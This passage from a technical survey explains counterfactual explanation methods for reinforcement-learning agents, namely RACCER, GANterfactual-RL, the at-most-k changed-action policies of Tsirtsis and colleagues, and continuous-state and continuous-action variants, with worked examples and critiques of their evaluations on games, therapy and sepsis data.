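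They compared RACCER with GANterfactual-RL, the method that translates a state from one action class to another. They asked 500 questions in the first game and 400 in the second, all about fully trained agents:

| | GridWorld: GANterfactual-RL | GridWorld: RACCER | Frozen Lake: GANterfactual-RL | Frozen Lake: RACCER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 100% | 75.4% | 100% | 80.75% |
| Realistic states | 76% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
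| Validity | 0.58 | 1.0 | 0.46 | 1.0 |
| Share of features changed | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| Distance in actions (scaled) | 0.98 | 0.13 | 1.0 | 0.15 |
| Unlikely actions | 1.0 | 0.79 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Uncertain outcome | 0.99 | 0.18 | 1.0 | 0.08 |

Much of the large gap in the three bottom rows comes from how the researchers measured it. GANterfactual-RL produces a state without a path, so to score it they built a tree of the agent's possible moves and looked for the state there. If they did not find it, they gave it the worst score, 1, on all three measures. Scores of 0.98 to 1.0 therefore mostly mean that the state was missing from the tree, and each failure to find it counts three times. RACCER also minimises these three measures, while GANterfactual-RL does not take them into account.

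The difference in validity also comes partly from how the methods are designed. RACCER discards invalid states, so its validity can only be 1.0, whereas GANterfactual-RL always returns an answer, even an invalid one. The share of all questions that receive a valid answer is a fairer measure. RACCER still leads on this measure, with 75% against 58% in GridWorld and 81% against 46% in Frozen Lake, but by much less than on validity.

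RACCER changed fewer features than GANterfactual-RL, which surprised Gajcin and Dusparic. They suspect this is because GANterfactual-RL was made for images, while the states in both games are represented as short lists of discrete features. The comparison may therefore understate how well an editing method could do on these tasks. An exact search over named features, like Elashkin and Grumberg's, would have been a stronger baseline on validity and the number of features changed, though that method appeared only later.

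RACCER found no answer to 123 questions in GridWorld, but in 80 of them a well-trained agent would never take the action in question. For example, if the dragon is in the rightmost column, the agent never needs to go left. The same was true of 72 of the 77 unanswered questions in Frozen Lake, which leaves 43 real failures in GridWorld and 5 in Frozen Lake. Editing the state could answer the question about going left by moving the dragon to the other side of the board, which would show that the agent heads towards the dragon. No action in the game moves the dragon, so the reachable-state definition excludes this simple explanation.

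Gajcin and Dusparic also expected GANterfactual-RL to perform poorly with partly trained agents, whose erratic choices make the action classes hard to tell apart. When the agent was trained for a tenth of the usual time, GANterfactual-RL's validity in Frozen Lake fell from 0.46 to 0.20. RACCER also did worse there, answering 43.5% of the questions, down from 80.75%. When Gajcin repeated the test for the thesis, GANterfactual-RL answered far fewer questions in Frozen Lake but slightly more in GridWorld. Gajcin concluded that partly trained agents do not necessarily make it perform worse.

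### Did reachable states help people?

Gajcin and Dusparic recruited 153 people online for a study in GridWorld, and 121 remained after attention checks. Of these, 58 saw counterfactuals from GANterfactual-RL and 63 saw RACCER's. Each person studied ten situations for each of two agents. Every situation came with one counterfactual state in which the agent would have chopped and another in which it would have shot. The participants then predicted what each agent would do in ten new situations, without seeing any explanations.

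The RACCER group predicted 76.19% of the actions correctly and the other group 70.94% (p = 0.0185, in a one-sided test of whether the RACCER group did better). That is about one more correct answer in 20. The study had no group without explanations, so we cannot tell how much either kind of counterfactual helped.

The difference is also hard to attribute to reachability. In the automated test, the agent did not choose the intended action in about four in ten of GANterfactual-RL's states for this game. If the states in the study were similar, the GANterfactual-RL group was learning from examples that were often wrong. People might have done just as well with edited states that were valid but unreachable.

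The participants also had to choose which of the two agents they would use to save money and which to save time. One agent preferred long but cheap routes, and the other chopped through walls to finish quickly. The RACCER group chose correctly in 53.17% of cases and the other group in 58.62%, while guessing would give 50%. The difference between the groups was not significant. Gajcin suggests in the thesis that explanations of single decisions may not be suited to conveying an agent's overall preferences.

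Participants rated RACCER's explanations as more useful, detailed and complete, but not significantly more trustworthy, reliable or actionable. The result for actionability (p = 0.0729) does not clearly support the original argument that reachable states would give people advice they could follow.

### Searching the past as well as the future

The tree search was slow, went only forwards and returned a single state. Gajcin therefore developed two more versions. RACCER-Advance searches forwards from the actual state. RACCER-Rewind goes back five steps and searches for other ways the episode could have gone from there, with different actions or different chance outcomes.

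Both use an evolutionary algorithm that starts with 24 action sequences, combines and alters them over 25 generations, and keeps the best. It returns every valid state that no other state beats on all three measures, rather than adding the measures together, so the user can get several counterfactuals and nobody has to choose weights.

Gajcin tested these versions on the two games and on two larger tasks. One was driving on a three-lane highway, and the other was growing a tomato plant in changing weather. This time, only valid states counted for every method, which makes the share of questions answered easier to compare:

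| Task | GANterfactual-RL | Tree search | RACCER-Advance | RACCER-Rewind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | 69% | 80% | 81% | 71% |
| Stochastic GridWorld | 18% | 85% | 80% | 74% |
| Highway | 66% | too slow | 100% | 100% |
| Farm | 26% | too slow | 32% | 35% |

Most of the earlier gap disappears in Frozen Lake, but it becomes much wider in GridWorld. The tree search could take an hour to find one counterfactual on the larger tasks, so Gajcin excluded it from those tasks. The evolutionary versions took 3 to 7 seconds in the small games, about a minute and a half in the farm task, and about eight minutes in the highway task, where simulating the other cars takes time.

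Gajcin also searched more thoroughly for paths to GANterfactual-RL's states, using a genetic algorithm to find actions that would lead there from the actual state or from a state a few steps earlier. The search found a path in fewer than 5% of cases in the two small games. It can miss paths that exist, but the result supports the claim that states with similar features often cannot be reached from one another in a few actions.

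The counterfactual states that RACCER found were close but rarely likely. In the small games, the tree search found counterfactuals just under two actions away on average. No version scored above 0.32 for likelihood on any task, where 1 is the best score. Gajcin finds this unsurprising, since an agent usually has to depart from its preferred actions to reach a state where it would behave differently. In the farm environment, repeating the recommended actions led to the desired decision only about a quarter of the time.

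### A bike-sharing network with 250 actions

The hardest test in the thesis was CitiBikes, a simulation based on New York's bike-sharing system. An agent moves bikes between five stations to prevent shortages. Each action specifies a station to take bikes from, a station to send them to, and a number of bikes up to ten, which gives 250 possible actions, compared with seven in the farm environment. Gajcin chose 100 important decisions and, for each one, asked why the agent had not taken another of its four most common actions.

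Both evolutionary versions produced an answer to every question, in about two minutes each, and every state they generated was valid under the rules of the simulation. GANterfactual-RL took 14 hours to train and then produced answers in milliseconds, but only 39% of its states were valid.

However, RACCER got the worst possible scores on the measures that define a near world. Every counterfactual was five actions away, the maximum the search allowed, and certainty of outcome was 0.00, so anyone who repeated the actions would almost never arrive at a state where the agent made the other choice. The search had found these states by luck. They were literally reachable, but they failed the requirements of recency and certainty, which are meant to make reachability useful. Gajcin suspects that with so many actions available, the agent chooses any particular one in too few states for the search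 to find a good example nearby.

Gajcin and colleagues returned to the bike network in their 2026 study of self-adaptive systems, which adjust their own behaviour as conditions change. They compared GANterfactual-RL with all three versions of RACCER on 100 decisions, and each method answered 99% of the questions. RACCER-Advance took 35 seconds per answer, RACCER-Rewind took 71 and the tree search took 191. GANterfactual-RL took less than a millisecond, after about 16 hours of training. The tree search changed 31% of the features on average, compared with 57% to 69% for the others.

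These results look better than those in the thesis, but the question was easier. Because there were so many actions, the researchers accepted any state in which the agent did something else. Sending six bikes instead of seven could count as a different decision, and an explanation of that difference may not interest anyone. They also didn't report distance in actions, likelihood or certainty, so it is unclear whether the counterfactuals were any nearer than before. They left testing whether the explanations help people to future work.

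All versions of RACCER also need a simulator that can run the task repeatedly. For the bike network, the researchers had to add a function that resets the simulation to any intermediate state. When only records of past episodes are available, Gajcin proposes learning a model of the environment from them, but any errors in that model would carry over into the explanations.

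## The view that a few actions in a past episode should change

Under the changed-action definition, an explanation shows how a recorded episode could have turned out better. Edited and reachable states instead show when the agent would have chosen another action. Tsirtsis and colleagues, who introduced the changed-action definition, give the example of a physician whose patient does not improve over a course of treatment. An explanation would identify a few treatment decisions that could have improved the patient's prognosis if made differently.

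### At most k different actions

Write sₜ and aₜ for the recorded states and actions over T steps, and s′ₜ and a′ₜ for those of the altered episode, which begins in the same first state. The task is to find the rule π for choosing actions that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} R(s'_t,a'_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{1}[a'_t\neq a_t]\le k$$

The first sum is the return of the altered episode. The second counts the steps at which the altered episode's action differs from the recorded one. This count must not exceed k, however the altered episode unfolds. The average uses counterfactual probabilities from the Gumbel-max model.

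The limit k on changed actions is the only measure of nearness, so once an action changes, the later states can differ from the recorded ones as much as the environment allows. The loan method fixes the desired result and looks for the smallest change, whereas here the user sets k and the algorithm looks for the best result within that limit.

For the delivery robot with k = 1, the best single change is to the first move, although the accident happened at the second. Going up at the start brings the return after two moves to −2, while any change to the second move leaves it at −12.

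### Why the answer is a policy

The robot's fall shows exactly when the gust blew, so the altered episode can take only one course, and a list of actions is a complete answer. Most records leave some uncertainty about what would have happened. A patient given a different drug on Monday might have been better or worse on Tuesday, and the best treatment on Tuesday depends on which. Tsirtsis and colleagues therefore look for a policy that gives an action for every situation the altered episode might reach. Each run of this policy produces one altered episode, whose changed actions are one explanation, and another run may produce a different explanation.

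The policy applies only to the episode it was built from and is not meant to guide future decisions. *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning* (2025) contrasts this approach with work that makes minimal changes to an agent's whole strategy so that the agent reaches desirable states with high probability.

If k is the maximum number of actions that may change, an explanation needs a policy only when k is at least 2. Until the first change, the altered episode repeats the recorded states, because the same action in the same state with the same chance events has the same result. If k = 1, all actions after the change must match the record, so the list of actions is fixed even though the later states may be uncertain.

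With more changes available, the policy must depend on how many it has used. Two versions of the altered episode can reach the same state at the same step but have different options, because one has a change left and the other has none. Tsirtsis and colleagues therefore enlarge the state from s to the pair (s, l), where l is the number of changes so far. Taking the recorded action leaves l unchanged, and taking any other action raises it by 1. The policy also depends on the step number, since each step has its own recorded action and its own counterfactual probabilities.

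### Solving the problem backwards

The algorithm uses dynamic programming, which solves the last step first and works back to the beginning. Let h(s, r, c) be the highest average return obtainable from state s with r steps and c changes left. Suppose the next action is a and leaves b changes for later. The best average return is then

$$q(a,b)=R(s,a)+\sum_{x}p(x\mid s,a)\;h(x,\,r-1,\,b)$$

where p(x | s, a) is the counterfactual probability, at that step, that the next state is x. If â is the recorded action at that step and at least one change is left,

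$$h(s,r,c)=\max\Big\{\,q(\hat a,\,c),\ \ \max_{a\neq\hat a}\,q(a,\,c-1)\Big\}$$

The first option keeps the recorded action and leaves all c changes available. The second uses one change to take the best alternative action. When c = 0, only the first option is available, and when no steps remain, h is 0. The answer to the whole problem is h(s₀, T, k), and the policy takes the action that achieved the maximum at each point.

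With n states, m actions, T steps and at most k changes, the algorithm's running time grows in proportion to n²mTk. For every combination of step, state and number of changes left, the algorithm compares m actions and sums over n possible next states for each. With 20 states, 10 actions, 20 steps and three changes, this takes about 240,000 operations, which a computer finishes almost instantly. Estimating the counterfactual probabilities takes longer, about a minute per episode in the researchers' artificial tests.

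The n² term, where n is the number of states, becomes a problem when several features describe the state. Ten features with five levels each give almost ten million states, and the square of that number is far too large for the method to be practical. Tsirtsis and colleagues restrict the method to problems with few states and few actions.

### Two days of treatment, worked by hand

A patient receives drug A or drug B on each of two days. The score for a day depends on the patient's condition that morning and the drug:

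| Condition in the morning | Score with drug A | Score with drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill (day 1) | 0 | −1 |
| Worse (day 2) | 0 | 4 |
| Better (day 2) | 6 | 5 |

In the record, the patient was ill on day 1 and received A, then was worse on day 2 and received A again, for a return of 0. Suppose the counterfactual probabilities for the patient's state on day 2, had they received B on day 1, are 0.6 for better and 0.4 for worse.

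The calculation starts with day 2. If no change is left, the patient must receive A, so h(worse, 1, 0) = 0 and h(better, 1, 0) = 6. If one change is left, the patient can receive the better drug for either condition, so h(worse, 1, 1) = 4 and h(better, 1, 1) = 6.

Now take day 1 with one change allowed. Keeping A leads to the recorded "worse" with certainty and saves the change for day 2, while switching to B uses it up:

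$$h(\text{ill},2,1)=\max\{0+4,\ -1+0.6\times 6+0.4\times 0\}=\max\{4,\ 2.6\}=4$$

The best explanation is that the patient should have received B on day 2.

If the limit is two changes, switching on day 1 still leaves one for day 2:

$$h(\text{ill},2,2)=\max\{0+4,\ -1+0.6\times 6+0.4\times 4\}=\max\{4,\ 4.2\}=4.2$$

The best plan is now to give B on day 1 and then choose A if the patient is better and B if they are worse. No fixed list does as well. "A then B" averages 4, "B then B" averages 3.6 and "B then A" averages 2.6. The first change also falls on a different day under the larger limit, so we cannot find the best pair of changes by adding a second change to the best single change.

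Sampling from this plan gives "B then A", with a return of 5, in 60% of cases and "B then B", with a return of 3, in the other 40%. The second return is lower than the 4 that a single change on day 2 would have given. Tsirtsis and colleagues prove that their policy has the highest average return, though they describe it as providing the best explanation for every way the altered world could unfold. A user who sees only one sampled explanation could be too optimistic or too pessimistic.

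### Tests on artificial tasks

Tsirtsis and colleagues first tested the algorithm on artificial tasks with 20 states, 10 actions and 20 steps. The states are numbered 0 to 19, and the reward at each step is the number of the current state. For every combination of state and action, one next state has a weight of 1 and the others have random weights between 0 and α. The researchers then convert these weights into probabilities. When α is 0, the current state and action fully determine the next state. When α is 0.4, as in the main test, the most likely next state has a probability of only about 0.2.

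They generated 500 episodes from ten such tasks, using an agent that took the best action 95% of the time and otherwise picked another action at random. Changing up to k actions always improved the expected return, and by more as k increased. The method could hardly have failed this test. Repeating the recorded actions gives the recorded return, so the expected improvement cannot be negative, and a larger k only adds options.

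As the level of uncertainty, α, rose, the average return of the altered episodes fell, but their improvement over the recorded episodes grew. Tsirtsis and colleagues conclude that explanations may be most valuable in highly uncertain settings. However, they note that even the best possible policy can choose an action that looks poor in hindsight. A large improvement may therefore reflect bad luck in the recorded episode rather than a mistake the agent could learn from.

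Uncertainty also makes the answer harder to present. The researchers sampled 100 altered episodes for each recorded one and counted the distinct sets of changes. When uncertainty was high, this number rose rapidly with k, since each extra change can depend on what happened after the earlier ones. They recommend a fairly low k so that a person can take in the results.

### Depression therapy in hindsight

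The researchers then applied the method to records from a clinical trial comparing hypnotherapy with cognitive behavioural therapy for mild to moderate depression. They used data from 73 patients in the cognitive behavioural group who had attended 10 to 20 weekly sessions. The state was the patient's score on a standard questionnaire, grouped into five levels from no depression to severe. The action was the theme the therapist chose for the session. The researchers sorted 24 topics into 11 themes, such as relapse prevention and behavioural activation, which includes planning pleasant activities and improving the daily routine.

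Each session scored from 1 point for severe depression to 5 points for no depression. The researchers estimated transition probabilities from the patients' records, starting from the assumption that severity rarely moves more than one level between sessions. They kept the themes of the first and last sessions fixed. For the other sessions, they allowed only themes that at least one therapist in the data had used at the same level of severity.

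With up to three changes, most patients' expected return rose only modestly. The improvement exceeded 3% for 20% of patients. For someone who stayed at the moderate level for 20 sessions and so earned 60 points, 3% is 1.8 points, slightly less than the gain from spending two sessions one level lower. Allowing more changes made little difference to the average. When at most four changes were allowed, there were fewer than ten distinct explanations per patient on average, few enough to show to a therapist.

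Tsirtsis and colleagues interpret the small gains as a sign that most therapists had chosen themes almost optimally. The gains would also be small if the choice of theme had little effect on severity, or if five broad levels were too coarse to show a difference.

For one patient examined closely, three changes raised the expected return by 9.5%. The policy most often changed the eleventh, fourteenth and seventeenth sessions. The patient had shown some signs of recovery but began to get worse at the eleventh. The policy consistently used behavioural activation in place of some sessions on cognitive restructuring, which deals with identifying and checking negative thoughts. Most of the 1,000 altered episodes sampled were better than the recorded one, and the best largely avoided the relapse.

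The researchers showed this recommendation to a clinical psychology researcher who had helped write the trial's published protocol. She said it was sensible because cognitive restructuring is very hard to apply when symptoms are severe, and therapists quite commonly use behavioural activation instead. Her comment shows that the recommendation fits clinical practice, at least for this patient, but she could not say whether the patient would have recovered.

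The numbers are not evidence of a treatment effect either. The trial compared two whole therapies and did not assign session themes at random. Therapists chose the themes, and may have done so in response to things the severity score does not measure, such as a patient's energy or recent events at home. If they tended to use behavioural activation with patients who were about to improve anyway, the improvement would appear in the model as an effect of the theme.

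The data are also sparse, with at most 1,460 sessions spread over 55 combinations of severity and theme, each with five possible next levels. An algorithm that picks the highest expected return will tend to favour themes whose estimated benefit is too high by chance. No therapist tried the suggested changes on a new patient. Tsirtsis and colleagues say that the results depend on their modelling assumptions and do not imply malpractice, and they call for a study with the therapists who made the original decisions.

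### Recorded actions in a changed situation

After the policy has used its k changes, it must repeat the recorded actions. Kazemi, Lally and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes*, object that the altered episode may have reached states where those actions make little sense. Suppose a change at session 11 had prevented the relapse. Unless the policy used further changes on the later sessions, the therapist would still have to hold the ones chosen for a patient in relapse. The number of changes then partly measures how many later actions need changing because of the first change.

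The alternative is to let the agent respond to the change. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* describes methods in which the user proposes an action and the agent's policy chooses the ones that follow. Researchers now apply a similar method to language-model agents, which carry out tasks by calling software tools. In *ReplayRCA* (2026), the experimenters replay the recorded actions to restore the environment to a chosen step, substitute a different action, and let the same agent continue. They compare the result with a control run in which the agent continues after its original action. *CausalFlow* (2026) also replaces single steps in failed runs and re-executes the later ones, looking for minimal repairs that lead to success.

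Methods that let the agent continue after a changed action count only the change that the investigator makes. The agent may act quite differently from then on, so an alternative with one substituted action could differ from the record in dozens of others, all of which count under the at-most-k definition. Fixing the later actions isolates the effect of the specified changes, while letting the agent continue shows whether it could have recovered by itself after one better decision.

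### Counting and weighting the changes

The user also has to choose k, and a poor choice can hide a simple answer or produce a needlessly complicated one. In *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) instead have the user set a target return, and the algorithm finds the smallest k that reaches it in expectation, which brings the definition closer to the loan method. They use the same counter of changes but require the result to hold for every model that fits the data.

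The choice of target strongly affects which actions should change. In one example, an agent on a grid walks into a fire. If the algorithm may change one action, it sends the agent back towards the start at the second step. Most of the altered episodes then avoid the fire, but none reach the goal. With two changes, it alters the move that led into the fire, and more than 60% of the altered episodes reach the goal. The explanation of how to avoid the fire is therefore shorter than the explanation of how to reach the goal, and it points to a different step.

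A plain count also treats all changes as equal, regardless of when they occur or how drastic they are. *ACTER* (2024), a method for finding action sequences that would have prevented a failure, uses several measures instead. It favours sequences that are similar to the recorded one and that change recent actions. In the delivery robot example, a strong preference for recent changes could mean passing over the only single change that would have kept the robot out of the ditch, because that change is the earliest one.

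### When the states are continuous

Many states vary continuously. A patient's blood pressure, for example, can take any value in a range, and grouping it into levels discards information. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2023), in *Finding Counterfactually Optimal Action Sequences in Continuous State Spaces*, keep the limit of k changed actions but let the state be a list of real numbers. The actions still come from a finite set.

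They assume a causal model in which each recorded step reveals its noise exactly. If g is again the function that gives the next state, the noise at step t is

$$u_t=g^{-1}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

and the next state in the altered episode is g(s′ₜ, a′ₜ, uₜ). In a simple version where the noise is added to a prediction, suppose the model predicts an organ-failure score of 8 and the patient's actual score is 9. The noise is +1. If the model predicts 6 under another treatment, the counterfactual score is 7. There is only one possible result, so the best explanation is a single list of actions, and a policy is unnecessary.

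This makes the answer simpler but the search harder. When there are few states, many histories lead to the same state, and dynamic programming solves the rest of the problem once for all of them. When states are real-valued, almost every history can lead to a different state.

Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez prove that finding the best counterfactual is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. Their proof uses the partition problem, which asks whether a collection of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. They construct an episode in which each recorded action adds one of the numbers to a running total, and changing the action leaves that number out. The final reward is 0 if the total is exactly half the sum of all the numbers and negative otherwise. With the numbers 3, 1 and 2, the recorded total is 6 and the reward is −3, but leaving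 out the 3 gives a total of 3 and a reward of 0. An algorithm that always found the best counterfactual would also solve the partition problem. The construction allows any number of changes, so the problem is hard even without the limit k.

They therefore use A*, a standard search method that explores the most promising routes first. Each point in the search combines a state, the number of actions changed so far and the time step. The search ranks points by the reward collected so far plus an upper bound on the reward still to come. To calculate the bound, they assume that similar patients stay similar if they receive the same treatment and have the same noise. For example, if the best future reward from a known state is at most 10, a state 0.5 units away can have a future reward of at most 10 + 0.5L, where L limits how quickly that reward can vary with the state.

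The known states come from the recorded episode and from 2,000 randomly altered versions of it. Because the bound is never too low, the first complete route that the search selects is the best one. In the worst case, the search may have to examine every possibility. With 12 steps, 25 actions and up to three changes, there are more than 3 million possible sequences, but in practice the search took about as much work as searching a full tree with some 7,400 endpoints.

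### Sepsis patients in intensive care

The researchers applied the search to 15,992 intensive-care patients with sepsis, using records divided into four-hour steps. Four of the 13 state features, such as demographic details, stayed fixed, and the rest were vital signs and the SOFA score, a standard measure of organ failure. The 25 actions combined five dose levels of intravenous fluids with five of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The aim was to lower the total SOFA score over the episode.

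With up to three changes, the median improvement was 5%. For 176 patients, or about 1.1%, it was at least 15%. In a smaller group of 200 patients with 12-step records, each additional change brought less benefit than the one before. According to the model, giving one patient more fluids early and replacing some later fluids with vasopressors would have lowered the patient's total score by 19.9%. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez call this case anecdotal, though they cite an observational study that links early fluids in septic shock to lower mortality.

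They conclude from the 5% median that clinicians' decisions were mostly close to optimal. As with the therapy data, this conclusion depends on the model having learned the effects of treatment correctly. It assumes that no unrecorded factor influenced both the treatment and the patient's condition, which is a strong assumption in intensive care, where doctors see much more than 13 features. The researchers suggest a more modest use for the method, picking out unusual cases for experts to review. Even a model with errors could save time if the cases it flagged were worth examining more often than randomly selected ones, but they did not test this.

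### When the actions are continuous

Counting changed actions stops working when an action is a quantity such as a dose. Raising an insulin dose by 1% and doubling it would each count as one change. Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, measure the size of each change relative to the recorded action and add up the results:

$$D=\sum_t\frac{|a_t-a'_t|}{|a_t|+\delta}$$

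The small constant δ prevents division by zero. The aim is to find a sequence that has a higher return than the recorded one while keeping the distance D as small as possible. In one example, a patient's insulin record for one hour has a return of 12.8, and an alternative with a distance of 1.13 has a return of 13.7.

The formula adds more distance for starting a treatment than for stopping the same dose. With δ = 0.01, raising a dose from nothing to 0.03 units adds 3, while cutting it from 0.03 to nothing adds 0.75. Stopping never adds more than 1, whatever the dose. The formula therefore favours explanations that leave treatment out over those that introduce it, a preference with no general medical justification.

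Dong and colleagues do not search for each explanation separately. They train a neural network to choose actions for a whole set of recorded episodes, and reward it for

$$G(\tau')-\lambda D$$

where G(τ′) is the return of the altered episode and λ sets the weight of the distance. The network can therefore make larger changes than necessary if they bring enough extra return. The method needs no causal model, because each altered episode is a new run in a simulator from the recorded starting state. But a new run also has new chance events, so a higher return may owe something to luck.

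They also tested versions that must follow a fixed rule in certain states, much as a clinician might have to follow a prescription. The tests used a diabetes simulator and Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad. The main measure was the share of test episodes for which at least one of several attempts achieved a higher return than the record. In Lunar Lander, the results were:

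| How the alternative chose actions | One gravity setting | Three gravity settings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network, no restrictions | 81% | 82% |
| Trained network, with the original policy at low sideways speed | 65% | 54% |
| Trained network, with both controls at zero at low sideways speed | 31% | 42% |
| Original policy run again | 61% | 50% |

In the diabetes simulator, all three trained versions beat a rerun of the original policy on this measure. A second measure was whether the trained network's extra gain over the rerun was large enough to justify any extra distance from the recorded actions. The unrestricted network passed in 67% of diabetes cases with one simulated patient and 86% with several. In Lunar Lander, it passed in 38% of cases with one gravity setting and 94% with three.

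The test sets were small, with 18 episodes for diabetes and 12 for Lunar Lander, each only 20 steps long. The rerun also shows that the main measure is easy to satisfy. The policy that had produced the recorded flights outperformed them in at least half of the cases when it flew again from the same starting points, with no attempt to work out which actions should have been different.

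## Whether nearness follows features or the order of steps

The same alternative can be close under one definition and far under another. On the grid below, a robot has to carry a parcel from the top left to the bottom right. A wall separates the two columns in every row except the first, and the wall has a door in row 2 that sticks.

| | Left column | Between the columns | Right column |
|---|---|---|---|
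| Row 1 | start | open | |
| Row 2 | | wall with a sticking door | |
| Row 3 | | wall | |
| Row 4 | dead end | wall | delivery point |

In the recorded episode, the robot goes down three times and then pushes right against the wall. A user asks why it isn't unloading the parcel. The policy unloads only at the delivery point, so all three definitions put the robot there in the alternative world, but they disagree about how far away that is:

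| Definition | What it counts | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Edited state | Change in column and row | 1 |
| Reachable state, from the dead end | Moves: three up, one right, three down | 7 |
| Reachable state, from the start of the episode | Moves: one right, three down | 4 |
| Changed action | Steps at which "right, down, down, down" differs from the record | 2 |

The edited-state distance does not take the wall into account. The changed-action distance is only 2 because the second and third recorded moves, both "down", happen to be useful in the right column too.

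Two states can also differ greatly in their features and be only a few steps apart. In Pacman, a player who runs into a ghost loses a life and the characters return to their starting places, so a single move changes much of the screen.

### Uncertain and one-way steps

Counting moves is harder when a move can fail. Suppose the robot is in row 2 of the left column, and the door opens on a quarter of attempts. Getting through it takes one action at best but four on average. Going round through row 1 always takes three moves, so the detour is shorter on average. Trying the door once and then taking the detour if it stays shut averages 1 + 0.75 × 3 = 3.25 moves, which is also longer than taking the detour straight away.

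Besides the average, another reasonable measure is the probability that the robot gets across in the moves it has left. With two moves left, that probability is 0.44 through the door and zero by the detour. With three, the door's probability rises to 0.58, but the detour is certain to work. RACCER scores a path's length and certainty separately, so the trade-off between them depends on how the two scores are weighted.

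Temporal distance can also depend on direction. Suppose the last move down to the delivery point takes the robot over a ledge that it cannot climb. The robot can still get from the dead end to the delivery point in seven moves, but it cannot get back. The usual feature distances are symmetric, so they place the two cells one column apart in both directions. They therefore treat a state the robot can never return to as no farther away than one it can still reach.

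Many chess moves cannot be undone, because pawns never move backwards and captures are permanent. A board that looks almost the same as the current one can therefore be out of reach. The unreachable position in Gajcin and Dusparic's survey came from FACE, a method for classifiers that favours counterfactuals connected to the original case by a path through well-populated parts of the data. Neighbouring boards on such a path are similar, but there may be no legal move from one to the next.

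In Gajcin's farming example, planting beans instead of tomatoes and watering more yesterday each change a single action, so the at-most-k rule does not distinguish between them. If the farmer planted 90 days ago, the bean explanation requires 90 days of different history, and an edit that swaps only the crop produces a bean plant with a tomato plant's height and watering record. The better explanation still depends on the farmer's purpose, since the bean explanation is no help this week but may be more useful for planning next year's crop.

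### The order of actions

Edits to features have no order. Raising an applicant's income and then cutting the debt produces the same form as cutting the debt first. Actions often don't work this way. A robot that takes a key and then opens a door gets through, but one that tries the door first ends up holding a key in front of a locked door. If g is the function that gives the next state,

$$g(g(s,\text{take}),\text{open})\neq g(g(s,\text{open}),\text{take})$$

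Both lists contain the same two actions, so an explanation that names the actions without their order leaves out what decides the result.

Comparing two lists position by position takes account of order but handles delay badly. Suppose the recorded actions are "right, right, up, open", and in the alternative the robot waits for one step first:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
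| Recorded | right | right | up | open | |
| Delayed | wait | right | right | up | open |

Three of the first four actions differ, although the robot carries out the same plan one step later. With a limit of two changes, the algorithm could not return this delayed plan, even if waiting would have let another robot clear the corridor.

Edit distance, which spell-checkers use, would count the delay as one insertion. This suits the example better, but it loses the direct match between each recorded decision and its replacement. That match lets Tsirtsis and colleagues tell a therapist which session to reconsider.

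### "Had you" and "if you"

The distances of 4 and 7 on the first grid belong to explanations in different tenses. "Had the robot gone right at the start, it would have reached the delivery point" describes what the robot could have done earlier. "If the robot goes back up and round, it will reach the delivery point" describes what it can still do from the dead end.

For a classifier, explanations about the past and the future differ only in wording. A bank can tell an applicant that a higher income would have led to approval, or that it will next time, and both statements describe the same change to the input of the same function. For an agent, the two kinds of explanation require different searches. Gajcin and Dusparic also suggest that explanations about the past could be used to locate mistakes in an episode, and explanations about the future to help guide an agent out of a dangerous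 state.

People also think differently about the past and the future. *A Review of Functions of Speculative Thinking* describes an experiment by Ferrante, Girotto and colleagues (2013), reported in *Improving the past and the future*, in which people who had just failed to unscramble words completed a sentence about how things would have been better or how they would be better next time. Those looking back tended to mention things outside their control, such as having more time, while those looking ahead tended to mention things they could control, such as using another strategy. Ferrante and colleagues suggest that thoughts about a better past may be less subject to reality checks and less likely to prepare people for another attempt.

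*Improving Physical Task Performance with Counterfactual and Prefactual Thinking* partly confirmed this pattern. Participants who looked ahead averaged 6.71 thoughts about things they could control and 0.21 about things they could not. Those who looked back averaged 1.79 and 4.00, but this difference was not significant with only 14 people in the group.

Both studies recorded thoughts that people came up with themselves, so they don't show how people respond to a machine's explanation. They are still a reason to doubt that a clinician who sees how last month's treatment could have gone better will automatically treat the next patient differently.

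### When a changed present implies a changed past

The counterfactual "had the robot been at the delivery point" doesn't specify how the robot got there. On one reading, something puts the robot there and the past stays the same. On another, its earlier moves must also have been different, because it can't pass through walls. The second reading is a backtracking counterfactual, in which a changed present implies a changed past.

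Von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022), in *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, give this reading a formal definition using structural causal models. The standard, interventional reading holds the noise variables fixed and overrides one of the equations. Backtracking keeps every equation and changes the noise variables instead, with a preference for small changes. Their example has three equations:

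$$X=U_X,\qquad Y=X+U_Y,\qquad Z=X+Y+U_Z$$

Suppose we observe X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2, so the noise values U_X, U_Y and U_Z must be 1, 1 and −1, and we ask what Z would have been if Y had been 3. An intervention sets Y to 3 and leaves X at 1, so Z = 1 + 3 − 1 = 3. Backtracking changes the noise values so that Y equals 3. Raising U_Y to 2 gives Z = 3 again, but raising U_X to 2 instead also raises X to 2 and gives Z = 4. Splitting the change evenly between them gives X = 1.5 and Z = 3.5.

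The answer depends on how readily each noise variable may change. In a version where the changes follow normal distributions, let r be the variance allowed for U_X divided by the variance allowed for U_Y. The average answer is then

$$X=1+\frac{r}{1+r},\qquad Z=3+\frac{r}{1+r}$$

Equal variances give the even split. The user still has to choose a distance, but between sets of background conditions instead of between states.

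The two readings can lead to opposite conclusions. In a standard example, a court orders an execution, a captain signals, two riflemen shoot and the prisoner dies. The counterfactual question is what would have happened if one rifleman had not fired. If we intervene on that rifleman alone, the other still fires and the prisoner dies. If we backtrack, we infer from his not firing that there was no signal and no court order, so the prisoner lives.

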